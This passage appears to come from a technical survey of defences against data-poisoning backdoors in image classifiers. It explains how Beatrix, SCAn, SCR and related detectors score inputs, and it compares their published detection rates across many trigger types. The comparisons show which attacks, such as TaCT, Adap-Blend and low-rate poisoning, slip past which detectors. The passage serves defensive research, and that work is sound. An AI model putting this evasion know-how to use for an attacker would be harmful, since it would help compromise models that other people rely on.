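The defender can't simply score the reference images against their own medians and MADs, because each image helps to determine the range and would tend to score too low. Ma and colleagues therefore set aside part of the clean data in repeated rounds:

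1. Choose a number of rounds, $T$.
2. In each round, draw a random share $1/T$ of the clean images and set them aside.
3. Calculate the medians and MADs from the remaining images, and score the images that were set aside.
4. After all the rounds, choose a percentile of the collected scores as the threshold.

A threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores gives a sample-level false positive rate of about 5%. The true positive rate also depends on how far the triggered images deviate, so the threshold alone doesn't guarantee any particular value.

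The defender can use one threshold for all classes or a separate one for each. Separate thresholds are imprecise with 30 images per class. If the 30 scores are independent, the actual false positive rate at a nominal 5% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A rate of 1% is not achievable, because a new clean image has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring higher than all 30. Setting a single threshold from all 1,290 reference images of GTSRB reduces the standard error at 5% to about 0.6 points. But if some classes vary more than others, most of the false alarms will fall in those classes.

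### How many orders to include

Ma and colleagues tested values of $P$ from 1 to 9 on a sample-specific attack. They set the threshold to catch either 95% or 99.5% of triggered images and measured the false positive rate on clean ones. The rate was stable from $P = 4$ onwards, while the time per image rose from 8.9 microseconds at $P = 1$ to 78.5 at $P = 9$. They therefore used $P = 4$ in their later experiments and consider the third or fourth order sufficient.

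Each of these detectors also includes all the lower orders, so the test shows when adding orders stops helping but not which order matters most. Sastry and Oore tested the orders one at a time and found that higher orders detected unfamiliar inputs better until the improvement levelled off. They stopped at order 10 because higher powers require extra computation to avoid numbers too large for the computer to store.

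The computation can reach that limit much sooner. The highest activation Sastry and Oore saw in a CIFAR-10 network was 6.5. At order 3, it contributes $6.5^6 \approx 75{,}400$ to a diagonal entry, which is more than the largest number the common 16-bit format can represent. A defender who runs the model in 16-bit precision should convert the activations to 32 bits before raising them to a power.

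### How much clean data Beatrix needs

Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class by default, which came to no more than 6% of any of their datasets. They found that Beatrix could still identify the poisoned class with only eight. It also did so when they randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of all 30 reference images.

Beatrix still identified the poisoned class when up to five of the 30 reference images, or about 16%, were replaced with poisoned ones. It was much more robust to this contamination than Sastry and Oore's detector, which uses the lowest and highest values as its limits.

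For example, suppose the clean values of an entry are normally distributed with a median of 10 and a MAD of 0.2, and every triggered image has a value of 14. The table compares three ways of setting the upper limit with 30 reference images.

| Upper limit | Limit, all images clean | Deviation of a triggered image | Limit, five contaminated | Deviation of a triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value seen | 10.6 | 0.32 | 14.0 | 0 |
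| Median + 10 MADs | 12.0 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 0.11 |
| Mean + 10 standard deviations | 13.0 | 0.08 | 25.8 | 0 |

With clean data, using the highest value as the limit gives the largest deviation. But a single contaminated image raises that limit to 14, so the entry no longer contributes to the score of a triggered image. With the MAD-based limit, the deviation shrinks gradually, falling to 0.04 with eight contaminated images and to zero with twelve.

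Another solution is to replace the lowest and highest values with percentiles. DEEL's *Gram method*, part of the documentation of a software library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, does this because percentiles become more accurate with more data, and it reports better results. Percentiles would protect against contamination only if the contaminated share were smaller than the share of values beyond the percentile. For example, the 95th percentile would not be enough if 16% of the images were contaminated.

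Contamination can also distort the decision threshold, which is a percentile of scores. If 16% of the reference images in every class carried the trigger and had the highest scores, the 95th percentile would lie among them. A defender using that threshold would catch only about 30% of triggered images, even if the ranges were still good. But if only one GTSRB class were contaminated, its five triggered images would make up just 0.4% of the combined scores and hardly affect a shared threshold. Ma and colleagues judged the effects of small and contaminated reference sets by whether Beatrix identified the right class, so the 16% figure doesn't establish that its detection of single images tolerates as much contamination.

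### MAD against variance

To test whether using the MAD helped, Ma and colleagues replaced the median with the mean and the MAD with the variance. They compared the two versions on models with sample-specific backdoors, 43 for GTSRB and 10 for CIFAR-10. The results below are for verdicts on whether a class is poisoned, which also depend on the kernel test. Recall is the share of poisoned classes that Beatrix flagged, precision is the share of flagged classes that were poisoned, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

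| Dataset | Measure of spread | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MAD | 100.0% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variance | 50.0% | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| GTSRB | MAD | 95.3% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | Variance | 97.7% | 77.8% | 86.6% |

On CIFAR-10, MAD found all ten poisoned classes and variance found five, so the large difference between them comes from five models. On GTSRB, variance found one more poisoned class than MAD but raised 12 false alarms instead of 6. MAD also did better on single images, with an F1 of 97.2% against 86.0% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% against 96.6% on GTSRB.

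Part of the difference may come from scaling rather than outliers, because the formula that Ma and colleagues print uses the variance instead of the standard deviation. An entry with a standard deviation of 0.3 then has a range of ±0.9 around its mean, or 3 standard deviations, while an entry with a standard deviation of 30 has a range of ±9,000, or 300 standard deviations. The rule is therefore strict for entries with small values and almost never flags anything in entries with large ones. If the experiment followed this formula, it compared MAD with a poorly scaled alternative, and measuring the benefit of robustness alone would require a test with the standard deviation. The case for MAD is strongest when the reference set may contain poison, because the contamination example shows that the standard deviation would also fail there.

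## Testing a class without a shared normal distribution

SCAn evaluates every class using the covariance of a single normal distribution, and Ma and colleagues argue that this fails when triggers differ from image to image. For a model with a sample-specific backdoor, they checked each feature with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which tests whether a set of numbers could have come from a normal distribution. About 60% of the features failed at the 5% significance level, compared with the roughly 5% expected if all the features were normal.

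SCAn looks for two groups with different means and the same covariance. Ma and colleagues also argue that the means hardly differ when triggers are sample-specific, so a test has to compare the spread and shape of the groups as well. Their evidence is a plot of the target class along its first two principal components, in which the groups overlap. As with the similar plots for TaCT, the groups could still differ in a direction the plot doesn't show.

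The Shapiro–Wilk result is unsurprising. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so their features can't take the negative values that a normal variable can. With thousands of images, the test can also detect a slight skew, so a failure doesn't show that the features are far from normal. If the tested images included both clean and poisoned ones, some features would fail even if SCAn's model were correct, because a mixture of two different normal distributions isn't normal.

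Tang and colleagues consider the multivariate normal distribution a good description of features from networks trained on tens of thousands of images. They infer this from SCAn's success at separating classes and do not report a test of normality.

### When a wrong model still ranks classes correctly

SCAn flags a class when its score $J$ is far above the scores of other classes, so a wrong statistical model matters little if it affects every class's score equally. The table shows the score of a clean class with 1,000 images and a single feature of variance 1, for four distributions of that feature.

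| Distribution of the feature | $J$ of a clean class |
|---|---|
| Normal | 637 |
| Exponential (strongly skewed) | 647 |
| Uniform | 750 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 500 |

Differences in the feature's distribution shape between classes matter more than whether any class is exactly normal. If the feature were uniform in every class, all the clean classes would score about 750, and a strongly poisoned class would still stand out. If some classes are uniform and others follow a Laplace distribution, clean scores range from 500 to 750, and the comparison becomes unreliable.

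A difference in spread alone is harder for SCAn to detect. Suppose a class has 950 clean images with a standard deviation of 1 and 50 triggered images with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. Separating the two groups correctly does not improve the fit, since their means are equal. $J$ still rises to about 770 because the whole class is more spread out than $S_\varepsilon$ predicts. But with clean scores varying by about 30, $J^*$ is only 4.4, below the cut-off of 7.39. If the triggered images had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead, $J$ would fall to about 593.

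Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest that non-normality isn't the main problem. On GTSRB, with the same network architecture, SCAn's class-level F1 fell from 96.2% for fixed triggers to 36.9% for sample-specific ones. If the features were about equally non-normal in both cases, something else must have caused the drop. Repeating the Shapiro–Wilk test on the models with fixed triggers would show whether their features were as non-normal.

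Researchers who know which images are poisoned could also test the objection about means directly by measuring the Mahalanobis distance between the clean and poisoned means and comparing the covariances of the two groups. A small distance for sample-specific triggers and a large one for fixed triggers would support the objection.

Sample-specific triggers don't always defeat SCAn. Yang and colleagues found that it identified the poisoned class on all three of their datasets when the attacker used steganography to hide a different pattern in each image. Ma and colleagues found that it identified only eight of 20 poisoned classes against the same attack on a subset of ImageNet.

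### How Beatrix compares two groups within a class

Beatrix makes no assumption about the distribution of the features. To judge a class, it does the following:

1. Divide the images of the class into flagged and unflagged ones, using their Gram-matrix scores.
2. Measure how much the feature vectors of the two groups differ. The result is the class's score, $R_t$.
3. Compare $R_t$ with the scores of the other classes by the median and the MAD, with the same formula and cut-off as SCAn.

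This step is meant to remove false alarms. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, Beatrix flags about 5% of the images in a clean class, but these should still resemble the rest of the class. In a poisoned class, the flagged images should mostly be ones that contain the trigger. BackdoorBench's version, as documented, stops after flagging individual images, so a defender who uses it has to add a test of whether the class is poisoned.

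### Maximum mean discrepancy

The distance in step 2 is a variant of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two samples through a kernel, a function $k$ that measures the similarity of two vectors. If $x$ and $x'$ come from one group and $y$ and $y'$ from the other, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)].$$

MMD is large when vectors resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group.

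The choice of kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. The linear kernel is the inner product $k(x,x') = x^Tx'$. Because the expected inner product of two independent vectors is the inner product of their means, the formula becomes

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \|\mu_x\|^2 + \|\mu_y\|^2 - 2\mu_x^T\mu_y = \|\mu_x-\mu_y\|^2.$$

The linear kernel therefore compares only the means. Beatrix uses the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\beta\|x-x'\|^2)$. For a single feature, its Taylor series is

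$$k(x,x') = e^{-\beta x^2}e^{-\beta x'^2}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{(2\beta)^n}{n!}\,x^n x'^n.$$

The Gaussian kernel's expansion contains every power of $x$, so maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with this kernel compares infinitely many averages. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) describes this as a distance between all the moments of the two distributions, such as the mean, variance and skewness. Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that the Gaussian kernel is characteristic and the linear kernel is not.

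For example, suppose the unflagged images have the values −1 and 1 and the flagged ones −3 and 3. Both means are 0, so the linear kernel gives a distance of 0. With the Gaussian kernel and $\beta = 0.1$, the average similarities, including each value's similarity to itself, are:

- **Within the unflagged group:** $(1 + e^{-0.4})/2 = 0.835$
- **Within the flagged group:** $(1 + e^{-3.6})/2 = 0.514$
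- **Between the groups:** $(e^{-0.4} + e^{-1.6})/2 = 0.436$

The squared distance is then $0.835 + 0.514 - 2 \times 0.436 = 0.477$. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) reports the same contrast in an experiment on two different distributions with equal means. A test with the linear kernel detected the difference no more often than chance, while the Gaussian kernel detected it reliably. The Gaussian kernel's generality also has a drawback, as it missed more true differences than the linear kernel in another of the paper's comparisons.

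The result also depends on $\beta$. *Consistent Kernel Mean Estimation for Functions of Random Variables* (2016) explains that a kernel that is too wide makes all distributions look the same, while one that is too narrow makes each point similar only to itself. In the example, the squared distance is almost 0 at $\beta = 0.0001$. It is almost 1 at $\beta = 10$, but any two pairs of well-separated values would give almost the same result, even if they came from the same distribution. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a common choice, the median heuristic, which sets the kernel's width to the median distance between all pairs of observations.

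MMD can also test normality more thoroughly than the Shapiro–Wilk test, which examines one feature at a time and so can miss cases where features are each normal but not jointly normal. *A One-Sample Test for Normality with Kernel Methods* (2015) develops such a test, which compares whole vectors with a normal distribution.

### What the regularized version measures

Beatrix uses regularized MMD, which subtracts a penalty for each group:

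$$\text{RMMD} = \text{MMD}^2 - \kappa_P\,E[k(x,x')] - \kappa_Q\,E[k(y,y')].$$

Ma and colleagues chose regularized maximum mean discrepancy (RMMD) because it is meant to work better when the groups are small and unequal in size. Danafar, Rancoita and colleagues introduced it in *Testing Hypotheses by Regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2013) and recommend setting both weights to 1. One of their tests compared normally distributed vectors with 25 entries that had equal means but variances of 1.5 and 1.8. RMMD detected the difference every time, ordinary MMD 88% of the time and the older Kolmogorov–Smirnov test 4% of the time.

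When both weights are 1, the within-group terms cancel and only $-2E[k(x,y)]$ remains. This avoids a bias in small groups, where each image's similarity to itself raises the within-group average. But the score also depends on how spread out the class is. The table shows this for normally distributed values with mean 0 and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Standard deviation, unflagged and flagged | MMD², linear kernel | MMD², Gaussian kernel | RMMD, weights of 1 |
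|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.69 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.16 | −1.15 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |

The last class has the highest RMMD, although its two groups are identical. A clean class with unusually large variation could therefore score higher than a poisoned one. SCAn has the same weakness. Using the median heuristic to set the kernel width separately for each class would give the first and last classes the same score. Ordinary MMD is zero for both classes with any kernel width.

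The argument for weights of 1 is also incomplete. Danafar and colleagues derive this value by minimizing the variance of the statistic, but a test's power also depends on how much the statistic changes when the distributions differ. In their experiments with 200 samples per group, weights of 0.8 worked best.

Ma and colleagues rely on a proof that RMMD is approximately normal in large samples to attach a confidence level of at least $1-10^{-9}$ to their cut-off. But the proof applies to repeated samples from the same two distributions, whereas Beatrix compares scores from different classes, so this confidence level is no better justified than SCAn's.

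The defender also can't use the standard way of setting a threshold for a two-sample test, which is to shuffle the samples between the groups many times and record how large the distance becomes by chance. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this method relies on the samples being exchangeable, meaning that if the distributions are the same, any sample could equally well have been in either group. Beatrix flags images because they look unusual, so the groups may differ even in a clean class. Comparing classes with one another partly solves this problem, since Beatrix selects images the same way in every class.

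### Replacing the kernel with a Mahalanobis distance

To test whether the kernel helped, Ma and colleagues replaced RMMD with a Mahalanobis distance and left the scoring of single images unchanged. They used the models with sample-specific backdoors from their test of the MAD. Each model had one poisoned class.

| Dataset | Class test | Poisoned classes found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
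| GTSRB | RMMD | 41 of 43 | 6 | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | Mahalanobis | 33 of 43 | 12 | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | RMMD | 10 of 10 | 2 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 1 of 10 | 2 | 15.4% |

The kernel was clearly better on both datasets, but the experiment doesn't show why. A Mahalanobis distance compares only means, and it needs a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate for long feature vectors. Either limitation could explain the failure on CIFAR-10. MMD with a linear kernel would have distinguished between these explanations, because it compares only means but needs no covariance matrix.

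On GTSRB, the Mahalanobis version still found 33 poisoned classes, so the means of the flagged and unflagged images must have differed noticeably in many models. SCAn found only 19. Part of SCAn's difficulty may have been in dividing the class into groups, since the Mahalanobis version started from groups based on the Gram scores. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found four poisoned classes and the Mahalanobis version found one, but ten models are too few to say much about the difference.

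### Rebuilding each image from clean ones

Semantic counterfactual residualization (SCR), Yang and colleagues' method, removes ordinary variation before looking for poison. A class mean is a poor baseline for an unusually dark speed-limit sign, but a weighted average of several dark reference signs may come close to it. SCR therefore builds a separate clean baseline for each image and examines the residual, the part of the image's feature vector that the baseline doesn't explain.

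For an image with feature vector $h$ and clean reference vectors $h_j^r$ from the class on its label, SCR chooses weights $\alpha_j$ that minimize

$$\Big\|h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j^r\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j\alpha_j^2, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

The constraints keep the baseline among the reference images. Without them, a combination with large positive and negative weights could also reproduce the effect of a trigger. The term with $\lambda$ favours equal weights, so a very large $\lambda$ would turn every baseline into the class mean.

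SCR then processes each class as follows:

1. Subtract the baseline from every feature vector to get its residual $r$.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the residuals of the class, with one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift $u$:

$$p(r) = (1-\pi)\,N(0,I) + \pi\,N(u,I).$$

3. Measure the strength of the shift as $U = \|u\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a feature vector. Flag the class if $U$ is more than ten MADs above the median of all classes.
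4. In flagged classes, score each image by its residual's length along the shift, $s = u^Tr/\|u\|$.
5. Rebuild each clean reference image from the *other* references of its class, score it in the same way, and use these scores to set a threshold.

Step 2 fits the mixture by expectation-maximization to estimate the shared shift and the fraction $\pi$ of images that have it. SCR looks for a residual that many images have in common, because a large residual alone may come from ordinary variation that the reference images don't cover.

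The score in step 4 follows from the mixture. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

$$\tfrac12\|r\|^2 - \tfrac12\|r-u\|^2 = u^Tr - \tfrac12\|u\|^2,$$

so ranking images by $s$ is the same as ranking them by how much better the shifted group fits.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the first entry of each feature vector follows brightness, and the clean references are (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 2) and (10, 2). With $\lambda = 0$, SCR can exactly rebuild any point inside the rectangle they form, and it replaces a point outside with the nearest point on the edge.

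| Image | Feature vector | Baseline | Residual | Length of residual | Score along shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Very bright clean | (15, 1) | (10, 1) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Poisoned | (2, 5) | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Poisoned | (8, 6) | (8, 2) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The last image's baseline weights (10, 2) by 0.8 and (0, 2) by 0.2. The two poisoned images differ greatly in brightness, but their residuals point in the same direction.

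If the current estimates are $u = (0, 3.5)$ and $\pi = 0.1$, the mixture gives the poisoned images probabilities of 0.90 and 0.997 of belonging to the shifted group. Both clean images have a probability of about 0.0002. The next estimate of $u$ is the average of all the residuals in the class, weighted by these probabilities, so the very bright image hardly affects it.

With $u = (0, 3.5)$, the strength of the shift is $3.5/\sqrt2 = 2.47$. If the median strength across classes is 0.5 and the MAD is 0.1, this class lies 19.7 MADs above the median, so SCR flags it.

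The threshold for single images is

$$\tau = \bar s + t_{0.99,\,m-1}\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac1m},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ reference scores, and $t$ is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution. This distribution allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation from few images. With 30 references, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the threshold is 2.0, and SCR flags both poisoned images but neither clean one. If the same standard deviation came from only the four references in the example, the threshold would be 4.1 and SCR would miss both.

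This threshold should flag about 1% of the clean images in a flagged class if their scores follow the same normal distribution as the reference scores. The actual share seems to be much higher. On CIFAR-10, SCR's average false positive rate over all clean images was 1.96%. The target class holds about a tenth of the clean images, so if SCR flagged only that class, it removed about 20% of the class's clean images. A likely reason for the higher share is that SCR fits the shift to the same images it scores.

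### What SCR and SCAn assume

SCR also relies on normal distributions, but it assumes them for the residuals instead of the original feature vectors.

| | SCAn | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | One mean per class | A separate weighted average for each image |
| Spread around the baseline | One covariance for all classes, estimated from clean images | The identity matrix |
| Effect of poison | A second mean | A shift shared by many residuals |
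| Share of poisoned images | Not included in the score | Estimated with the shift |
| Class cut-off | 11.0 MADs from the median, in either direction | 10 MADs above the median |

Using the identity matrix means assuming that residuals have a variance of 1 in every direction and that no two entries vary together. This assumption is stricter than SCAn's, but the defender doesn't have to estimate and invert a large covariance matrix. SCR can therefore use very long feature vectors with 30 clean images per class. Yang and colleagues use the whole output of the last group of convolutional layers before pooling, which has 8,192 entries in the small ResNet-18 described earlier.

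The assumption does little harm if the baselines remove most of the ordinary variation. But suppose brightness still has a variance of 25 in the residuals, the other entry has a variance of 1, and the poison shifts images by (3, 4). SCR scores images along (3, 4). In that direction, the shift is 5 and the standard deviation of clean images is 3.1, so the groups are 1.6 standard deviations apart. SCAn's direction takes the covariance into account and would separate them by 4.0 standard deviations.

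Like SCAn, SCR tests for a difference in means, so it isn't designed to detect triggered images that differ only in spread. It still found nearly all the poisoned images in two attacks with sample-specific triggers, one using steganography and the other changing attributes of the pictured object. The triggers in those attacks must therefore have produced a common shift, even though they varied from image to image. Yang and colleagues did not test the generator-based attack on which Ma and colleagues based their objections, so it is still unknown whether that attack also produces a common shift.

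SCR's threat model has a single target class. The class comparison should tolerate a few poisoned classes, but if more than half are poisoned, the median comes from a poisoned class. SCAn and Beatrix have the same limit. When Ma and colleagues poisoned every class, they had to compare the raw values of $R_t$ with those of clean classes in another model. SCR also fits only one shift per class. If two triggers targeted the same class and moved its residuals in perpendicular directions, a score along one shift would not measure the other.

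### Which parts of SCR matter

Yang and colleagues replaced parts of SCR one at a time and averaged the sample-level true positive rate over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Baseline: mean of all references | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Baseline: mean of the five nearest references | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
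| Baseline: nearest reference | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score: length of the residual | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

The simpler baselines probably failed mainly at the class stage. With the nearest reference, SCR removed no clean images on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet either, which suggests it flagged no classes. The 44.4% for the class mean on Tiny ImageNet is what SCR would score if it caught every poisoned image in four of the nine attacks and missed the poisoned class in the other five.

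Subtracting a single reference image adds that image's peculiarities to the residual. Many images can share the same nearest reference, so even a clean class may appear to have a common shift, which makes the poisoned class stand out less. Averaging several references reduces this problem, and choosing the weights separately for each image worked best on all three datasets.

Scoring by residual length does not change the class stage, so those losses occurred among the images of flagged classes. In the two-dimensional example, the very bright clean image has a longer residual than either poisoned image. If some reference images have similarly long residuals, the threshold rises above the poisoned images' scores.

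The number of references affects both the baselines and the threshold. At the 1% level, the threshold lies 8.0 standard deviations above the mean reference score with three references, 3.0 with ten, 2.5 with 30 and 2.4 with 50. Consistent with this, the measured true positive rate improved little beyond 30 references per class, though more references continued to reduce the false positive rate. The choice of network mattered less. With four architectures, including VGG-16 and MobileNetV3-Large, the average true positive rate stayed above 98.9% on every dataset.

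## Measured detection rates by trigger and type of data

SCR's detection rates count samples, while most published rates for SCAn count classes, so comparing them directly can mislead. F1 scores can mislead too, because they depend on precision, which falls when clean items greatly outnumber poisoned ones, even if the detector hasn't changed. All the comparisons below come from researchers testing their own methods, and two teams testing the same method on the same attack sometimes got opposite results.

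### Source-specific triggers

Tang and colleagues compared class-level defences on the 1,376 GTSRB models described earlier, each with one poisoned class and 42 clean ones, and on 320 CIFAR-10 models. They gave SCAn 1,000 clean images. For each defence, they set the threshold to catch 95% of the poisoned classes and counted how many clean classes it flagged.

| Defence | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
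|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |

On GTSRB, 0.15% of the clean classes is about 87 false alarms, or one for every 16 models. When the threshold was set to catch 99.5% of poisoned classes, SCAn's false-alarm rate rose only to 0.19%. A defender can't set a threshold this way, because it requires knowing which classes are poisoned. The table therefore shows how well the scores separate poisoned classes from clean ones, and error rates at SCAn's usual cut-off may differ.

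SCAn's failures on TaCT in the tests by Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the CIFAR-10 tests used the same shares of poisoned and cover samples (2% and 3%). But those tests gave SCAn only 300 clean images instead of 1,000 and used a ResNet-18 instead of a smaller network, and either difference could be the cause.

Ma and colleagues say Beatrix covers source-specific triggers, but they don't test it on TaCT. The closest attack they test is a composite attack, which *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a variant of source-specific attacks. Its trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, so the model answers "bird" when an image mixes an aeroplane and a car. Beatrix caught 92.1% of these inputs at a sample-level false positive rate of 5%.

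Beatrix did much worse on TaCT. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it caught 46.5% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, 35.0% on Tiny ImageNet and 3.2% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it also flagged 4.2% of the clean samples, so flagging images at random would have worked as well.

Le and colleagues' TED++ is an alternative for checking inputs to a deployed model. At each layer, it ranks the clean images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. An input too far from that class gets the worst possible rank. TED++ then flags inputs whose ranks change unusually across the layers. With five clean images per class, its sample-level AUROC against TaCT was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on GTSRB. With two per class, it was 1.00 and 0.84.

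These results are less precise than they look. The published AUROC and F1 values are consistent with a test on about 50 triggered and 50 clean images, where one misclassified image changes the detection rate or the false-positive rate by two percentage points. Le and colleagues did not test SCAn or Beatrix.

### Sample-specific triggers

Ma and colleagues also ran other defences on their 43 GTSRB models with the generator-based attack and on 20 ImageNet models with the steganography attack. The table gives class-level results, with false alarms calculated from the published precision and recall.

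| Attack | Defence | Poisoned classes found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, GTSRB | Beatrix | 41 of 43 | 6 | 91.1% |
| Generator, GTSRB | SCAn | 19 of 43 | 41 | 36.9% |
| Generator, GTSRB | Activation clustering | 32 of 43 | about 500 | 11.1% |
| Steganography, ImageNet | Beatrix | 17 of 20 | 0 | 91.9% |
| Steganography, ImageNet | SCAn | 8 of 20 | 3 | 51.6% |
| Steganography, ImageNet | Activation clustering | 18 of 20 | 33 | 50.7% |

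Activation clustering had a low F1 score on ImageNet, but it found one more poisoned class than Beatrix. A defender who can investigate 33 false alarms over 20 models might accept them in exchange for the extra detection.

Ma and colleagues give 36.9% as the best previous result on the generator attack, but their table lists 69.4% for a defence called MNTD. MNTD trains a separate classifier to recognize backdoored models, and it judges whole models instead of individual classes. Half of its test models had backdoors, whereas only one in 43 classes was poisoned in the other tests, so high precision was much easier for MNTD to reach.

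Ma and colleagues also tested the detectors on single images, half of which had triggers from the generator attack. Beatrix had an F1 of 99.8% on GTSRB and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.3% and 33.0% for SCAn. SCAn's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 38% of the clean GTSRB images. On CIFAR-10, it flagged more of the clean images (45%) than of the triggered ones (29%).

When Yang and colleagues tested the steganography attack, SCAn did better than Beatrix this time. It caught 95.9% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, 99.6% on CIFAR-100 and 97.1% on Tiny ImageNet, without flagging any clean ones. Beatrix caught 87.9%, 6.3% and 87.9%. One possible reason is that SCAn's score grows with the size of the poisoned group, and judging from the poisoning rates, between a third and five sixths of each target class was poisoned.

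No published figure shows which method is better for sample-specific triggers in general. Beatrix has the stronger evidence on the generator attack, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. On the same attack, TED++ had a sample-level AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB. A harder attack, SSDT, uses a different trigger for each image and works only on chosen source classes. On SSDT, TED++ scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on GTSRB, but 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet.

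### Source-agnostic triggers

SCAn and Beatrix find poisoned classes about equally well when the trigger is fixed and works on any class. Ma and colleagues tested both on 172 GTSRB models with four such triggers. Beatrix found 168 of the poisoned classes and SCAn found 165, giving F1 scores of 96.8% and 96.2%. On 40 CIFAR-10 models, the two differed by one class. Beatrix had a larger lead on single GTSRB images, with an F1 score of 98.1% against 91.4%. SCAn is at a disadvantage there because it needs a group of triggered images.

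Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, retested SCAn, using the BackdoorBench version with only ten clean images per class. They compared it with their own method, VBD, which reconstructs the trigger and needs no clean data. The table shows sample-level F1 scores averaged over six triggers. The blended triggers had an opacity of 10%, 20% or 50%.

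| Trigger | SCAn, CIFAR-10 | VBD, CIFAR-10 | SCAn, Tiny ImageNet | VBD, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Blended | 96.1% | 96.3% | 84.2% | 91.6% |

These results show that SCAn can work with very little clean data when poison makes up much of the target class. The attacker put poisoned images amounting to 10% of the training set into one class, where they would make up about half of the images on CIFAR-10 and about 95% on Tiny ImageNet. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, poison makes up only about 9% of the class, and Yang and colleagues found that SCAn missed an ordinary patch trigger even with three times as many clean images.

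Aseervatham and colleagues also tested attacks that poisoned every class, moving triggered images from each class to the next. SCAn's F1 was zero in nearly every test, as expected from a method that compares each class with the median class. VBD averaged 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 66.5% on Tiny ImageNet with opaque triggers, but 73.3% and 17.2% with blended triggers.

### Twelve attacks with the same clean data

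Yang and colleagues provide the widest comparison, covering up to twelve attacks on three datasets. They used 30 clean images per class for methods that need clean data, and averaged each figure over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples that SCAn and Beatrix caught. "Missed" means that SCAn did not identify the poisoned class, and a dash marks an attack too weak on that dataset to include.

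| Attack and trigger | CIFAR-10: SCAn | Beatrix | CIFAR-100: SCAn | Beatrix | Tiny ImageNet: SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | missed | 62.4 | 95.6 | 26.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 96.4 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 76.8 | 96.7 | 48.1 |
| BPP (fewer colour levels) | missed | 98.4 | 98.8 | 2.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| FTrojan (altered frequencies) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
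| SSBA (steganography) | 95.9 | 87.9 | 99.6 | 6.3 | 97.1 | 87.9 |
| Adap-Blend (overlay with cover samples) | missed | 40.8 | missed | 13.6 | missed | 7.0 |
| TaCT (source-specific) | missed | 46.5 | missed | 3.2 | missed | 35.0 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 90.0 | 58.4 | 99.8 | 14.4 | 98.2 | 5.8 |
| BAAT (changed attribute, clean-label) | missed | 89.6 | missed | 94.0 | missed | 0.0 |
| COMBAT (learned pattern, clean-label) | 97.6 | 94.5 | – | – | – | – |
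| LC (adversarial noise, clean-label) | missed | 100.0 | – | – | – | – |
| SIG (wave pattern, clean-label) | missed | 99.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Average | 40.0 | 81.2 | 65.9 | 37.4 | 65.7 | 53.7 |

SCAn's results are almost all-or-nothing. Whenever it found the target class, it caught at least 90% of the poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones. A low share of poisoned samples in the target class, estimated from the poisoning rates, explains most of its failures. SCAn found the class in 16 of the 20 tests where that share was at least a third, but in only one of the other ten. The four failures at higher shares were against one TaCT, one BAAT and two Adap-Blend attacks.

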